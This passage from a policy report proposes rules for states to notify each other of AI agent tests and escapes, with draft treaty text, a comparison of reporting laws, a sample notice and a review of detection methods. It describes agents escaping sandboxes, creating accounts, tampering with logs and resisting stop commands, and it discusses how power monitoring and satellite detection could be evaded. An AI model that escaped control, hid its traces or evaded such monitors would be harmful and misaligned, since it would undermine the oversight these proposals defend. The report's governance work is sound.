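| 3. Failure to stop | The people responsible have tried to stop it, and it or a copy is still acting | Notice to all parties, because nobody can say where it will go next |
| 4. Damage to critical services | A hospital, power grid, water supply, payment system or emergency service has stopped or become unsafe | Notice to all parties, and a call to senior officials in the affected state |

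The Medicare breach would have been level 1. The Hugging Face breach and Anthropic's malicious package would both have been level 2. A state should report the highest level that the evidence supports so far and correct it later.

Level 3 needs a lower threshold than most definitions of loss of control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) uses the definition in the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which requires that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible". A government could spend weeks deciding whether an incident met that definition, but it can establish within hours whether a stop command worked. Level 1 already requires a notice for an undetected escape, like the one on the second day of the three-day test, so level 3 can be limited to failed attempts to stop the system.

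### Near misses

A near miss is an event in which agents try to escape, or partly escape, but don't enter anyone else's system. For example, an escape attempt at OpenAI failed in May 2026, and other agents later escaped through the same internal software store.

Aviation authorities investigate near misses without assigning blame, and banks use them to manage risk. Gomez and colleagues found no binding AI framework that requires near-miss reporting. That may change, because *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index of countries' AI policies, grades them partly on whether incident reporting explicitly covers near misses and early signs of major risks.

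States should not have to notify each other of every near miss. Agents probably test the limits of their sandboxes constantly, a near miss has not yet affected any foreign state, and each notice would describe a weak point in somebody's defences. Sidhu and colleagues also warn that a high volume of alerts burdens the people who check them. Developers should instead report near misses to their own government, which can look for patterns.

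The state of origin should still warn other states about a near miss that reveals a flaw in software their testers also use. It should do so as soon as the warning would no longer help an attacker. OpenAI's software store was a commercial product, so laboratories in other countries might have had the same flaw. Gomez and colleagues make a similar distinction. In their scheme, a near miss that exposes a failure affecting other systems or countries leads to an "alert", which means sharing information and does not require a coordinated international response.

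The dividing line must be easy to apply. If agents entered an outside system, the event is an incident, even if they did nothing there. The state should also treat the event as an incident if the logs are missing or unreliable and the developer can't rule out entry. Otherwise a developer would benefit from keeping poor logs.

### Exempting military tests

Armed forces will ask for an exemption, and a broad one would exclude some of the most dangerous tests from notification. A military team testing an agent for attacks on foreign networks has good reason to switch off the safeguards and supply real tools. If the agent escapes, it may be harder to stop than a commercial one, since its designers may have built it to avoid detection. NotPetya, the malicious program for which the United States indicted six Russian military intelligence officers, spread well beyond Ukraine and caused an estimated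 $10 billion in damage across 65 countries, according to Malik and colleagues. NotPetya was a deliberate attack that didn't use AI, but an agent that escaped from a defective test could spread in the same way.

Domestic oversight would not fill the gap. Malik and colleagues examined six bodies that oversee secret activities in democracies, including the intelligence committees of the US Congress and the British parliament. They concluded that, today, at most one could lawfully receive a notice about a particular operation.

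Civilian developers could also exploit a military exemption. Companies sell the same models to defence ministries and to the public, so a company could call an awkward test "military" if the exemption depended on the test's purpose. The exemption should cover only tests that armed forces or intelligence services conduct themselves on systems under their own command. A contractor's test in a commercial data centre would still require notification. Malik and colleagues leave purely defensive tools out of their proposal, but that exception would not suit AI tests, because people test defences by attacking them.

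The best compromise is to exempt military tests from prior notification but keep them under the incident rule. A state could then keep its model secret but would have to report any intrusion into another state's network. Some states would still keep quiet, because the notified state might take the notice as a confession of spying. The duty would not cover deliberate espionage, because an agent that a spy service sends into a foreign network is not being tested, and no government would agree to announce it.

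### Model wording

A prior trigger could read as follows. The numbers are suggestions that negotiators would need to set, and to review every year.

> 1. A Party shall notify the other Parties before a covered test begins on its territory or under its jurisdiction or control.
> 2. A test or training run is covered if the AI system can issue commands to computers, its model was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations or derived from one that was, and at least three of these conditions hold: (a) the system could reach an outside network by any route, even one that a setting keeps closed; (b) safeguards are weaker than those planned for release; (c) more than 100 copies run at once; (d) the run lasts more than 24 hours.
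> 3. For paragraph 2, all runs of the same model within 30 days count as one.
> 4. The duty to notify arises when any person with the power to approve the test does so or, if no one does, when the test begins. It applies whether or not the test has been found to be dangerous.
> 5. The test may begin on its planned date whether or not another Party has replied.
> 6. This article does not apply to tests that armed forces or intelligence services conduct on systems under their own command.

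This wording covers the three-day test if the company's model is large enough. Running several hundred agents for three days meets conditions (c) and (d). Condition (a) also applies because only one setting separated the practice network from the internet, even though the engineers believed they had sealed it. State A's duty to notify arises when a manager approves the test, and it extends to all the parties because State A can't tell which of them the agents might reach. If the company had used a network with no physical link to the outside and kept its safeguards on, the test would have met only two conditions, and State A would have owed no notice.

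The incident trigger has no minimum model size and no military exemption.

> A Party shall notify every state concerned when an AI system, during a test, a training run or any other use before its release, (a) enters a computer system or account without the consent of its owner, or (b) continues to act outside its limits after the people responsible have tried to stop it. The duty arises when anyone responsible for the AI system first records facts that make such an event likely. It applies whether or not anyone has suffered harm or established the cause, and whether or not the Party had to announce the test. A state is concerned if an affected computer is, or may be, on its territory. If the Party cannot tell where the computer is, it shall notify all Parties.

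In the three-day test, this rule requires nothing on the second day, because nobody responsible for the agents has noticed anything. On the third day, the engineer sees unexpected traffic to an outside address and records it before cutting the connection. The duty arises at that moment, although the company doesn't yet know how far the agents got. If the address shows that the server is in State B, State A must notify State B of a level 1 incident. If the logs later show that the agents also used the stolen files to enter a hospital's computers, State A must raise the incident to level 2 and notify any other state where those computers may be.

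## Passing a notice from the developer to other states

Once the incident trigger applies, the news has to get from an engineer in State A to whoever runs the server in State B. The developer detects the escape and tells its government, which assesses the report and notifies other states through its contact point. Those states then confirm the notice and respond. The EU, three American states and China have written rules for how developers report to government, but most are too slow to warn other states in time, and few would clearly apply to the three-day test.

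### Inside the company

The engineer who cuts the connection on the third day may not realise that the government needs to know, or may have to ask a manager, the security team and a lawyer before reporting the escape. A company can avoid this delay by always having someone on call who is allowed to report an escape without approval. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) recommends that developers keep response plans ready and build working relationships with "defenders", the agencies and other bodies that can act on a warning. The paper is about newly discovered capabilities, but its advice fits escapes at least as well, because an escape leaves less time to act.

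The engineer may also work for a contractor. The American state laws put the duty to report on the company that trained the model, so a testing firm such as Irregular has no such duty. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says that California's law doesn't protect model evaluation companies from retaliation for reporting. The law protects a developer's own staff only if they are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who happens to notice strange traffic may not qualify, though California's general whistleblower law might still protect her.

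### What the developer must tell its government

The EU has the most detailed rules. Its AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets deadlines. A company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for a breach of fundamental rights or serious harm to health, property or the environment. The count starts when the company learns that its model was involved. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies can show in other ways that they comply with the Act, and the Commission could begin enforcing these rules in August 2026.

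A company's first report under the code gives the dates, the harm and the victim, the chain of events, the model and the evidence that it was involved, what the company has done, and what it recommends the authorities do. If the company doesn't know something yet, it says so and sends the report anyway. It then sends an update at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. A notice between states could follow the same sequence, but much faster.

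The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, gives a developer 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The report includes the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved the company's internal use of the model. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours, but it may send that report to any appropriate authority, including a law enforcement agency. The most urgent report could therefore go to an office that doesn't know whom to contact abroad.

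New York and Illinois chose shorter deadlines. The text from the New York State Senate (2026) gives developers 72 hours to report an incident to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, starting when the company determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe one has. Without the second starting point, a company could delay the deadline by putting off its own conclusion. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the governor signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

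The Illinois law takes effect the same day, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that its audits start a year later. Developers must report to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. They have 72 hours to do so, as in New York, or 24 hours in urgent cases, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*.

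In China, the rules on generative AI services require a provider that finds illegal content or misuse to stop it and "promptly" inform the authorities, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025). The rules on deepfakes call for "timely" reports. China's rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, set specific deadlines of one hour for larger incidents affecting critical infrastructure and four hours for most other network operators. But these rules mainly apply to the operator whose network is harmed, so if State B were China, they would help it learn of the intrusion from the victim.

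China also has emergency guidelines for generative AI, which a national standards committee issued in September 2025. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes their ten categories of incident, four levels of severity and four phases, from prevention to recovery. The guidelines cover cyberattacks that use AI and recommend automated monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs, but they are guidance rather than law. Zhang and colleagues conclude that China's current measures mostly target harmful content and ordinary security problems.

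| Rules | Who reports to whom | Deadline | Tests inside the company | Passing reports abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, to the EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | Doubtful if no version of the model is on the market | Allowed with a confidentiality arrangement |
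| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if life is at risk | Covered, if the harm is great enough | Federal and state bodies only |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same developers, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours; 24 if life is at risk | Covered, if the harm is great enough | "Other governmental entities"; foreign ones not mentioned |
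| Illinois, SB 315 | The same developers, to the emergency agency and the attorney general | 72 hours; 24 if life is at risk | Covered, if the harm is great enough | Federal and state bodies only |
| China, AI service rules | Providers of public AI services, to the authorities | "Promptly" or "timely" | Not covered before a service is offered to the public | No express provision |

### Which tests these rules cover

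The EU's AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. A company could claim this exemption for a model it has never released, but the code treats different versions of a model as one model, including versions with few or no safeguards. If the company in the three-day test had already released a restrained version, the unrestrained one that escaped might not be exempt. The code also lists cyberattacks as a kind of serious cybersecurity breach, which is the closest any of these texts comes to describing the three-day test.

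The three American laws cover what happens inside a company, but their definitions of an incident mostly require death, injury or enormous damage. They also require large developers to send in a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. California might learn from such a summary that a company runs hundreds of hacking agents, but not that some of them are in a foreign server.

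These laws mostly don't cover government testers. New York defines a "person" as an individual or a nongovernmental body, so a public institute that trained or tested a model would not have to report. All three American laws also exclude lawful federal government activity from their definitions of catastrophic risk. A state that wants to report its own agencies' accidents therefore needs an internal order to those agencies as well as a law for companies.

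### Whether a report can leave the country

Under Article 78 of the AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the European Commission and member states may share confidential information with regulators outside the EU if they have an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. The article does not affect existing rights and duties to send out warnings. An EU government could probably warn State B about its server straight away, but might need an arrangement before it handed over the company's logs. Negotiating one after an escape would take too long, so any agreement on notices should include the confidentiality terms.

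The American laws add a step. California's Office of Emergency Services and its attorney general may pass a report to the federal government, but they don't have to, and they must first "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, security and public safety. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the final text, uses almost the same wording. The federal government conducts the country's foreign relations, so a warning to China could depend on whether a California official decides to forward the report. CalMatters (2025) adds that even the legislature and the governor may receive reports with supposed trade secrets removed.

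The US government once received some information directly from developers under Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023. The order required developers of very large models to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, security and safety test results. In 2024 the department proposed collecting reports quarterly, so the scheme would not have provided urgent warnings. O'Brien and colleagues found that weaknesses in the scheme also limited what the government could do with the information. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department finalized its proposal.

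The White House accord of September 2026 doesn't replace the order. The Associated Press described it as a promise by top technology firms to "self-police". It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, and nobody can enforce it in court. An auditor might eventually find an escape that a company had kept secret, but the reported terms don't require the company to tell the government about escapes.

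A new federal rule could fix much of this without repealing the state laws. California, New York and Illinois all let developers comply by following a federal reporting rule that the state has designated as equivalent or stricter, even if that rule doesn't require a report to the state. One report to one federal office could therefore satisfy the federal government and all three states. That office could also be the country's contact point, or be located alongside it.

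The penalties would also need to rise. California can fine a large developer at most $1 million for failing to report, which is less than OpenAI says it spends in two days searching its old logs.

For notices between states, the domestic rule could be short:

> A developer, and anyone who tests an AI system for it, shall report to the national contact point within 12 hours of first recording facts that make an incident likely. The report need not explain the cause. The developer shall also warn the owner of any affected computer as soon as it can identify the owner, without waiting for the government.

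The last sentence keeps the law from delaying direct warnings. OpenAI warned Hugging Face and Services Australia directly, and a rule that made companies wait for official clearance would have delayed both messages. If the government has promised to notify other states within 24 hours, the 12-hour deadline for companies leaves it another 12 hours to do so. If it gave companies 72 hours instead, it could break its promise to State B before the company's notice was due.

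### What the government decides before it sends anything

The official who takes the company's call has to find out where the affected computer is, whether the agents are still active, what State B can do about it, and which details must stay secret. Finding the cause is less urgent. Someone with technical training can usually answer the urgent questions from the company's first few log entries, which is a good reason to have one on every shift.

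O'Brien and colleagues propose a "coordinator", a single government office that receives reports and passes the important ones to the agencies able to act. They took the idea from cybersecurity, where researchers who find a flaw in a product often tell the people who can fix it before they tell the public. Their proposal is for one country, but such an office could also deal with foreign contact points. It would need authority to send a first notice on its own, because a notice that the foreign ministry, the intelligence services and the trade department all had to approve would probably arrive after the damage was done.

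The same researchers warn that vague definitions make companies report too much, because they fear being liable for not reporting, and that the extra reports can overwhelm the people who read them. An office should therefore be free to close a case quickly when the logs show that nothing left the sandbox. It should record the reason, because the same fault may occur at another company.

The contact point has to work at night and during holidays. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime already requires each party to have one available at all hours, although that contact point is meant to help police gather evidence. An AI contact point needs the same staffing, plus a second route in case the first is down or under attack. It also needs a way to verify who is calling, because an attacker could forge a notice telling a hospital supplier to shut down its server. Governments can sign their messages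 digitally, and the recipient can call back on a number the two sides exchanged in advance.

### A notice for the three-day test

Suppose the test began at 09:00 on the first day and the agents entered the supplier's server at about 14:00 on the second. The engineer recorded the strange traffic at 10:00 on the third day and cut the connection 12 minutes later. State A sent a short warning that afternoon. The table shows the full notice it could send on the morning of the fourth day. All details are invented, and the times are in UTC, which computer logs commonly use.

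| Item | What State A writes | May it withhold this? |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Full notice, day 4, 10:00. Level 1, unauthorised access. Accident during a test. Follows our warning of day 3, 13:00. | No |
| System type | About 400 AI agents using one unreleased general-purpose model, with some safeguards off. | The model's name, size and test scores, as trade secrets |
| Start and stop | Test began day 1, 09:00. Agents entered your server day 2, about 14:00. Connection cut day 3, 10:12. | No; State B needs to know how far back to search |
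| Connections | From our address 203.0.113.24 to one server of a hospital supplier in your country. | The names of victims in other states, for their protection |
| Observed behaviour | Agents used a flaw in the server's file-sharing software, copied about 2,000 files and created the account "backup-2". | No, but both states keep the flaw confidential until its maker repairs it |
| Signs of the traffic | Requests every two or three seconds, day and night; each names its software as "lab-client 0.9". | No |
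| Steps taken | All agents stopped. Logs saved. Copied files locked away, unread by staff. | How the agents got out of the sandbox, until the developer closes the route |
| Not yet known | Whether the agents used any password in the files, or reached other servers. | No |
| Help requested | Close the account. Keep your logs. Tell us of any other address that showed the same signs. | No |
| Next update | Day 6, 10:00, or sooner if the level changes. Duty officer's name and number attached. This notice admits no liability. | No |

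The signs that identify the agent's traffic are probably the most useful item in the notice, and neither the EU's list nor California's includes them. With an address, a time range and a software name, State B can search thousands of other computers for visits from the same agent. An agent might change its address or the name it gives, so the notice should describe several signs, including some that are harder to disguise, such as the timing of its requests.

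State A can withhold the escape route while other laboratories may still have the same fault. Whether to withhold the developer's name is harder to decide. Knowing the name doesn't help protect the server on the first day, so State A could leave it out at first. The final report should include it, because the supplier can't exchange evidence with the developer or sue it without knowing who it is.

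California's rule on published safety documents is a good model for handling information removed from a notice. When a developer removes something from one of those documents, it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the full version for five years. State A could do the same when it removes information from a notice to State B. State B would then know that something was missing, and the original would still exist if the two governments later disagreed about the removal.

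### Who should receive it

State A could send the notice only to its main rival, as the US-China channel would allow. That is the quickest arrangement to set up, but a hospital supplier in a smaller country would get no warning.

When a developer notifies a state of an incident, the best default is for that state to pass the notice to the states likely to be affected. The main difficulty is working out which states those are, because an internet address often points to a data centre, and the company renting the machine may be in another country. The state that received the notice should notify the state where the machine is and ask it to find the customer. If the customer is in a third state, the two governments can bring in that state's government.

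If nobody can tell where the agents or their software have gone, as with Anthropic's malicious package, all states need to know. But a message to nearly 200 governments will leak, and some of those governments may want to use the flaw themselves. The notice to all states should therefore describe the signs of the traffic and the steps to take, but not the method of entry. It should name the supplier only if State B agrees, because the supplier may have other weaknesses that an attacker could use.

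An international body could keep the list of contact points, translate messages and record when each one arrived. Small states would benefit most, since they can't maintain a separate channel with every country that tests AI. But no existing body has this job, and if every notice had to pass through one office, a fault or a political dispute there could stop them all. It would be better for states to notify each other directly and send the body a copy at the same time. Its record of arrival times would help settle arguments about who was late.

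The rival may need a copy of the notice even when the server is in a third country. If State B is the rival's ally, or the supplier also serves a military hospital, the rival's security services may see the intrusion and suspect an attack. State A could tell the rival that there had been an accident and that it was over, and leave the details to State B.

State A can't address a prior notice only to the states at risk, so it has to send the notice to its rival, to all parties, or to a body that holds notices for them. The last option reveals the least, since the body could keep a notice sealed and open it only if a state reported an unfamiliar agent during the dates the notice covered.

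### The timeline in hours

Hour 0 in this timeline is the engineer's first record of the traffic.

| Hour | What happens |
|---|---|
| −20 | Agents enter the supplier's server |
| 0 | The engineer records unexpected traffic, then cuts the connection 12 minutes later |
| 1 | The company's on-call officer phones State A's contact point |
| 3 | State A sends State B a short warning, by telephone and in writing |
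| 4 | An official in State B calls back to confirm it |
| 6 | The supplier finds the new account, closes it and takes the server offline |
| 12 | State B sends its first questions |
| 24 | State A sends the full notice |
| 72 | State A sends an update: the company has read all the logs and found no other server |
| 720 | State A sends a final report on the cause, 30 days after the first record |

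The short warning at hour 3 could read:

> AI agents from a test in State A entered a server at the attached address, starting at about 14:00 yesterday. This was an accident, and the connection is closed. Look for new accounts and keep the logs. We do not yet know what the agents took. We will send details by 10:00 tomorrow.

State A has almost nothing to check before sending this message, and if it guesses wrong, someone at the supplier loses an hour. State A also commits in the message to sending the next one by a fixed hour, so State B knows when silence has become a problem.

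In this timeline, the agents' account stays open for 26 hours: 20 before anyone in State A notices, one more before the company reports, two while State A prepares the warning, and three until the supplier closes the account. If the company instead waits as long as the law allows and the other times stay the same, the account stays open for 37 hours under the 12-hour rule above, 97 under New York's 72-hour limit, 145 under the EU's five-day limit, and 385, or just over 16 days, under California's 15-day limit. When the company takes 15 days to report, it hardly matters how quickly the two governments can contact each other.

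### What State B should do with it

State B should first confirm that a person has read the notice. An automatic reply shows only that a machine received it, and OpenAI's email to Services Australia reached its inbox without trouble. One hour is a reasonable limit for confirming an urgent notice. If no confirmation comes, State A should try the second contact, then State B's embassy, and then the supplier or the company that hosts its server.

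State B then needs a domestic chain of contacts to reach the supplier. Many governments have a national computer emergency team that can find the owner of a network address and explain what to do. The supplier should copy the server's logs before cleaning anything, because a hurried administrator can easily destroy evidence of where the agents went next. Meanwhile, the national team searches other networks for the same signs, going back to the hour the test began in case the reported time of entry is wrong.

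Questions should go back through the same contact point, so that both sides have one record. State B might ask for a list of the copied files or samples of the agents' commands, or ask whether any other test is still running. State A should answer within a day or say why it can't. State B should also report what it finds, including anything that contradicts the notice. For example, it may find a second account on the supplier's server that doesn't appear in the company's logs, much as Hugging Face held evidence that OpenAI needed.

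Restraint is the hardest thing to ask of State B. It can block the address and disconnect machines at once, since those steps only protect its own networks. But it should not hack the company in return, or punish State A because of the notice alone. An agreement could ask recipients to wait 72 hours, until the first thorough update is due, before imposing sanctions or banning the company's products. Without this delay, a government would learn that reporting an accident leaves it worse off than hiding it. The wait should end early if the intrusion continues or State A stops answering, and State B should keep any legal claim it has.

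State B also has to keep the secrets it receives. If one of its officials leaks the flaw in the file-sharing software, criminals may use it against hospitals in any country, and State A will share less in its next notice.

### Drills and weak links

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly tests whether the nuclear contact points answer, in exercises called ConvEx. The simplest only check that messages arrive and that somebody replies. Every few years, a much larger exercise simulates a serious accident and its consequences across borders. AI contact points could begin with the simple kind, on unannounced dates that include weekends and national holidays. Every message would need a clear label saying it was an exercise, so that nobody mistook it for notice of a real escape.

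The two states could also test whether a company would notice an escape, which a test of the telephone line doesn't show. State B could set up a harmless server and give its address to a small team in State A. The team would have a decoy program, with no AI in it, connect to that server from inside a developer's sandbox, without the developer's ordinary staff knowing. The two governments could then measure how long each step took, from the first connection to State B's reply. Only a few people at the company would need to agree to this, but they would have to be senior enough to call off the test.

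Governments that don't trust each other enough for a live drill could work through a past incident on paper. Experts told VOA that the US and China could show they were serious about the channel by using the November 2026 round of their talks to exchange information about recent incidents. One way to do this would be to go through the Medicare breach hour by hour, which wouldn't require either side to reveal anything about a current model.

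Drill results would also help show where to spend money. Suppose the developer notices half of all escapes in time, and each of the other four steps works on time in 95% of cases. If the steps fail independently, the whole chain works in 0.5 × 0.95⁴ = 41% of cases. If the contact between governments never failed, the chain would still work in only 43% of cases. If developers instead noticed 80% of escapes, it would work in 65%. These numbers are hypothetical, but the incidents of 2026 also suggest that detection is the weakest step, and diplomats have the least control over it.

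Some failures would affect several steps at once. An agent that tampers with the company's logs can delay detection and make the notice wrong, so the company should copy its logs to a system that the agents can't reach. Governments that quarrel can close the contact point just when suspicion is greatest. An agreement could require contact points to stay open even if the parties suspend all other talks, though a government could break that promise. The developer's direct warning to the supplier would then be the only warning left, and it works only if someone at the supplier reads it.

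## Detecting tests that no one declared

A state that owes a notice can keep quiet. State A's government might order the company in the three-day test to tell nobody, or might deliberately avoid asking what the company is running. State B would then have to discover the test itself. Outsiders can see far less of a test than of a missile launch. A test is also much smaller than a large training run, which keeps a huge building busy for months. During a test, the chips do inference, which means running a finished model rather than training one, and this is much the same work they do when serving customers.

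### How much smaller a test is

Suppose 1,200 agents, about as many as used the message board in the Hugging Face case, each occupy one AI chip for 72 hours. Suppose also that a developer trains a model on 100,000 chips for 90 days. One chip can often serve several agents, but a very large model may need several chips to run, so a real test could use several times fewer or more chips than this.

| | Test | Training run |
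|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1,200 | 100,000 |
| Duration | 72 hours | 2,160 hours (90 days) |
| Chip-hours | 86,400 | 216 million |
| Power, at one kilowatt per chip | 1.2 megawatts | 100 megawatts |

The test uses 0.04% of the training run's chip-hours, or about 52 minutes of work for the whole 100,000-chip cluster. Even if inspectors could account for the training run to within 1%, the remaining error could hide 25 such tests.

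This matters because most research on verifying AI agreements concerns much larger activities. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider the use of thousands of chips for several months. They expect that small-scale use of an advanced model could go undetected within the margins of error of power meters and similar sensors. Their fairly hopeful conclusions about large-scale AI therefore aren't evidence that other states could verify compliance with a duty to announce tests.

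### Finding the chips

A chip register would record who owns each AI chip and where it is. New chips are fairly easy to follow because few companies make them. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors, and only three firms make the special memory they need.

Chips already sold are harder to trace. The research organisation Epoch AI has matched 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Those chips could run more than 800 tests of the size assumed here at once. Knowing a chip's owner also doesn't reveal its location, and Epoch AI has traced only 15% of the chips to specific buildings.

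Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would rather track chips than search for secret data centres, partly because developers are getting better at making many small sites work as one. Inspectors could count the chips at each site and install cameras to make sure none left. Alternatively, they could verify each chip's rough location remotely by timing its responses to servers around the world, since signals take longer to travel farther. Inspectors could start counting as soon as states let them in, but remote checks probably need chips that are harder to tamper with.

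Even a perfect register of chips would not reveal the three-day test, because a chip that serves customers on Monday can run a hacking agent on Tuesday without moving or changing owners.

Satellites have the same limitation, and they also miss small sites. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable detection at about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100 chips. A site of that size needs cooling towers or large chiller plants that look out of place on such a small building. A 1,000-chip site can use the kind of air-cooled equipment found on hospitals and supermarkets, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an image classifier by Joshua Clymer that found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every one below. That is a single public study, and intelligence agencies may do better. But a separate building for the 1,200-chip test would be well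 below the 10-megawatt limit.

Electricity records would narrow the search only a little. Koopmanschap and Barten use estimates that between about 1,300 and 30,000 data centres worldwide draw more than one megawatt, and many factories and hospitals also draw power day and night. State B would need help from State A's electricity companies, which a government hiding a test could forbid. And if the company runs its test in a known data centre, the satellite picture and the monthly electricity bill might both look normal.

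### Recognising what the chips are doing

AI training produces a rhythm in power use that a meter can detect. The chips compute together, pause to exchange results, and start again about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method that follows this rhythm even as it speeds up and slows down. In simulations, the method caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter could be placed where power enters the building, outside the operator's control.

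They then tried eight ways of hiding the training. The best disguise escaped detection in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but over a whole day the detection method still caught 87% of the disguised runs. In a small real training experiment, training with this disguise took 93% more computation to reach the same result. However, the power data were all simulated, and an operator could also use large batteries to smooth out the rhythm in power use.

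Agents under test would probably not produce this rhythm. A data centre serving many requests at once constantly adds and removes them, so Kimpson and colleagues model its power use as having no steady rhythm. They warn that bulk evaluation, in which a tester puts a long list of questions through a model, may look like training. A meter might therefore flag some tests, but only as suspected training. Tests of agents that keep stopping to wait for a website or a program would probably look more like ordinary customer use.

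Researchers have also built prototypes that monitor single chips. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. From five-second recordings, they could tell training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) describes a classifier trained on more than 100 hours of the hardware's own readings, including readings from 59 training jobs disguised as something else.

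The newest prototype shows most clearly why this work doesn't carry over to tests. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, trained a monitor to recognize a chip's supply current during permitted work and flag everything else. It flagged at least 99.9% of the periods in which the chip was training. But the permitted work was idling and inference, so such a monitor would probably not flag a hacking test, which also runs inference. The prototype also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate reliably, but if 10,000 chips each had a false alarm that often, inspectors would receive more than 1,100 an hour.

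What separates a test from ordinary service is its content, such as the task, the tools and the missing safeguards. To see that, a monitor has to read the data going into and out of the computers. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes how rivals could do this without handing over their secrets:

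1. Devices on the network cables record what the chips receive and send.
2. The records stay in the data centre. The other state gets only a short code calculated from each one, which would no longer match if someone altered the record.
3. The other state later picks some of the codes at random.
4. The operator feeds the matching records into a sealed computer, which gives only an answer in an agreed form, such as whether the work broke the rules.

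Cankaya wants this system to catch a government that secretly uses an approved model for a forbidden purpose, which is very close to an undeclared test. In principle, states could add it to existing data centres using parts already on sale. But it is still only a design, and it would need guards, cameras and regular inspections at every site.

The rest of the field has paid much less attention to inference. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no comprehensive framework for governing it. One tool that Scher and Thiergart consider promising would limit how much data can pass between groups of chips. It would block large training runs but is designed to allow inference, so a state could install it in all its data centres and still run undeclared tests there.

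### Inspectors, employees and spies

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues includes challenge inspections, in which one state demands to see a site it suspects. These work for a hidden cluster of chips, which is hard to move quickly, but they work badly for a test, which would probably be over before inspectors arrived. They would find the same chips serving customers, and the evidence would be in logs that the operator could have deleted. Inspectors could still check whether a supposedly sealed network has a cable to the outside, which would be useful to know before the next test.

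Employees may know about a test while it is running. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes one of the simplest methods to set up, and suggest anonymous reporting, rewards and regular in-person meetings between staff and the people checking compliance. They would also let employees see some of what their employer has declared. This would be essential for a duty to inform, because an engineer can't report a missing notice if she doesn't know which notices the government has sent.

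Relying on people to report a secret test works better when more people know about it. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model, and Google listed 1,254 for its first Gemini models. Suppose each person who knows about a secret has a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. If 300 people know, the chance that at least one reports it is about 95%. But a test might need only ten people, which lowers the chance to about 10%. As AI systems take over more of the engineering, even fewer people may need to know.

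Intelligence agencies can intercept messages, recruit sources and break into computers without the other state's permission. They could therefore discover almost anything about a test, but their government may be unable to use what they learn. If State B publicly accuses State A, it may expose its source, and other countries may have no way to check the accusation. Small states could rely on an ally's agencies, as Baker and colleagues suggest, but the ally would decide what to share.

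### Traces on the victim's computers

If agents escape, some of the evidence is in State B, where State A can't easily delete it. The server address that Hugging Face found in its own investigation is one example.

Such traces are evidence of an intrusion, but not necessarily of a test, and a test that stays inside its sandbox leaves no traces on outside systems. Many victims also never look for traces, as the Medicare breach showed.

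The more victims there are, the harder an incident is to hide. If each victim independently has a 5% chance of tracing the intruder, a government can probably conceal a breach of one organisation. With 50 victims, the chance that at least one traces the intruder is about 92%. States could improve these odds by having their national computer emergency teams compare suspicious addresses and software names, even when they have received no notice.

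The table shows how far each method had developed by late 2026 and what State B might learn from it.

| Method | Status | What it could reveal about the three-day test |
|---|---|---|
| Sales records and chip registers | Partial private estimates exist; an international register is only proposed | Who owns the chips |
| Satellite images | In use | That a large data centre exists |
| Power readings that identify training | Simulated for whole data centres; prototypes for single chips | Probably only that the chips are not training a model |
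| Network recording with random checks | Proposed | What the agents were doing, if a check falls on the right records |
| Inspections | Routine for civilian nuclear material; proposed for AI | How the network is wired, and perhaps the logs |
| Whistleblowers | Protected by some national laws; programmes between states are proposed | Nearly everything, if one of a few people talks |
| Intelligence | In use, with mostly secret results | Possibly everything |
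| Victims' records | In use | The intrusion and perhaps its source |

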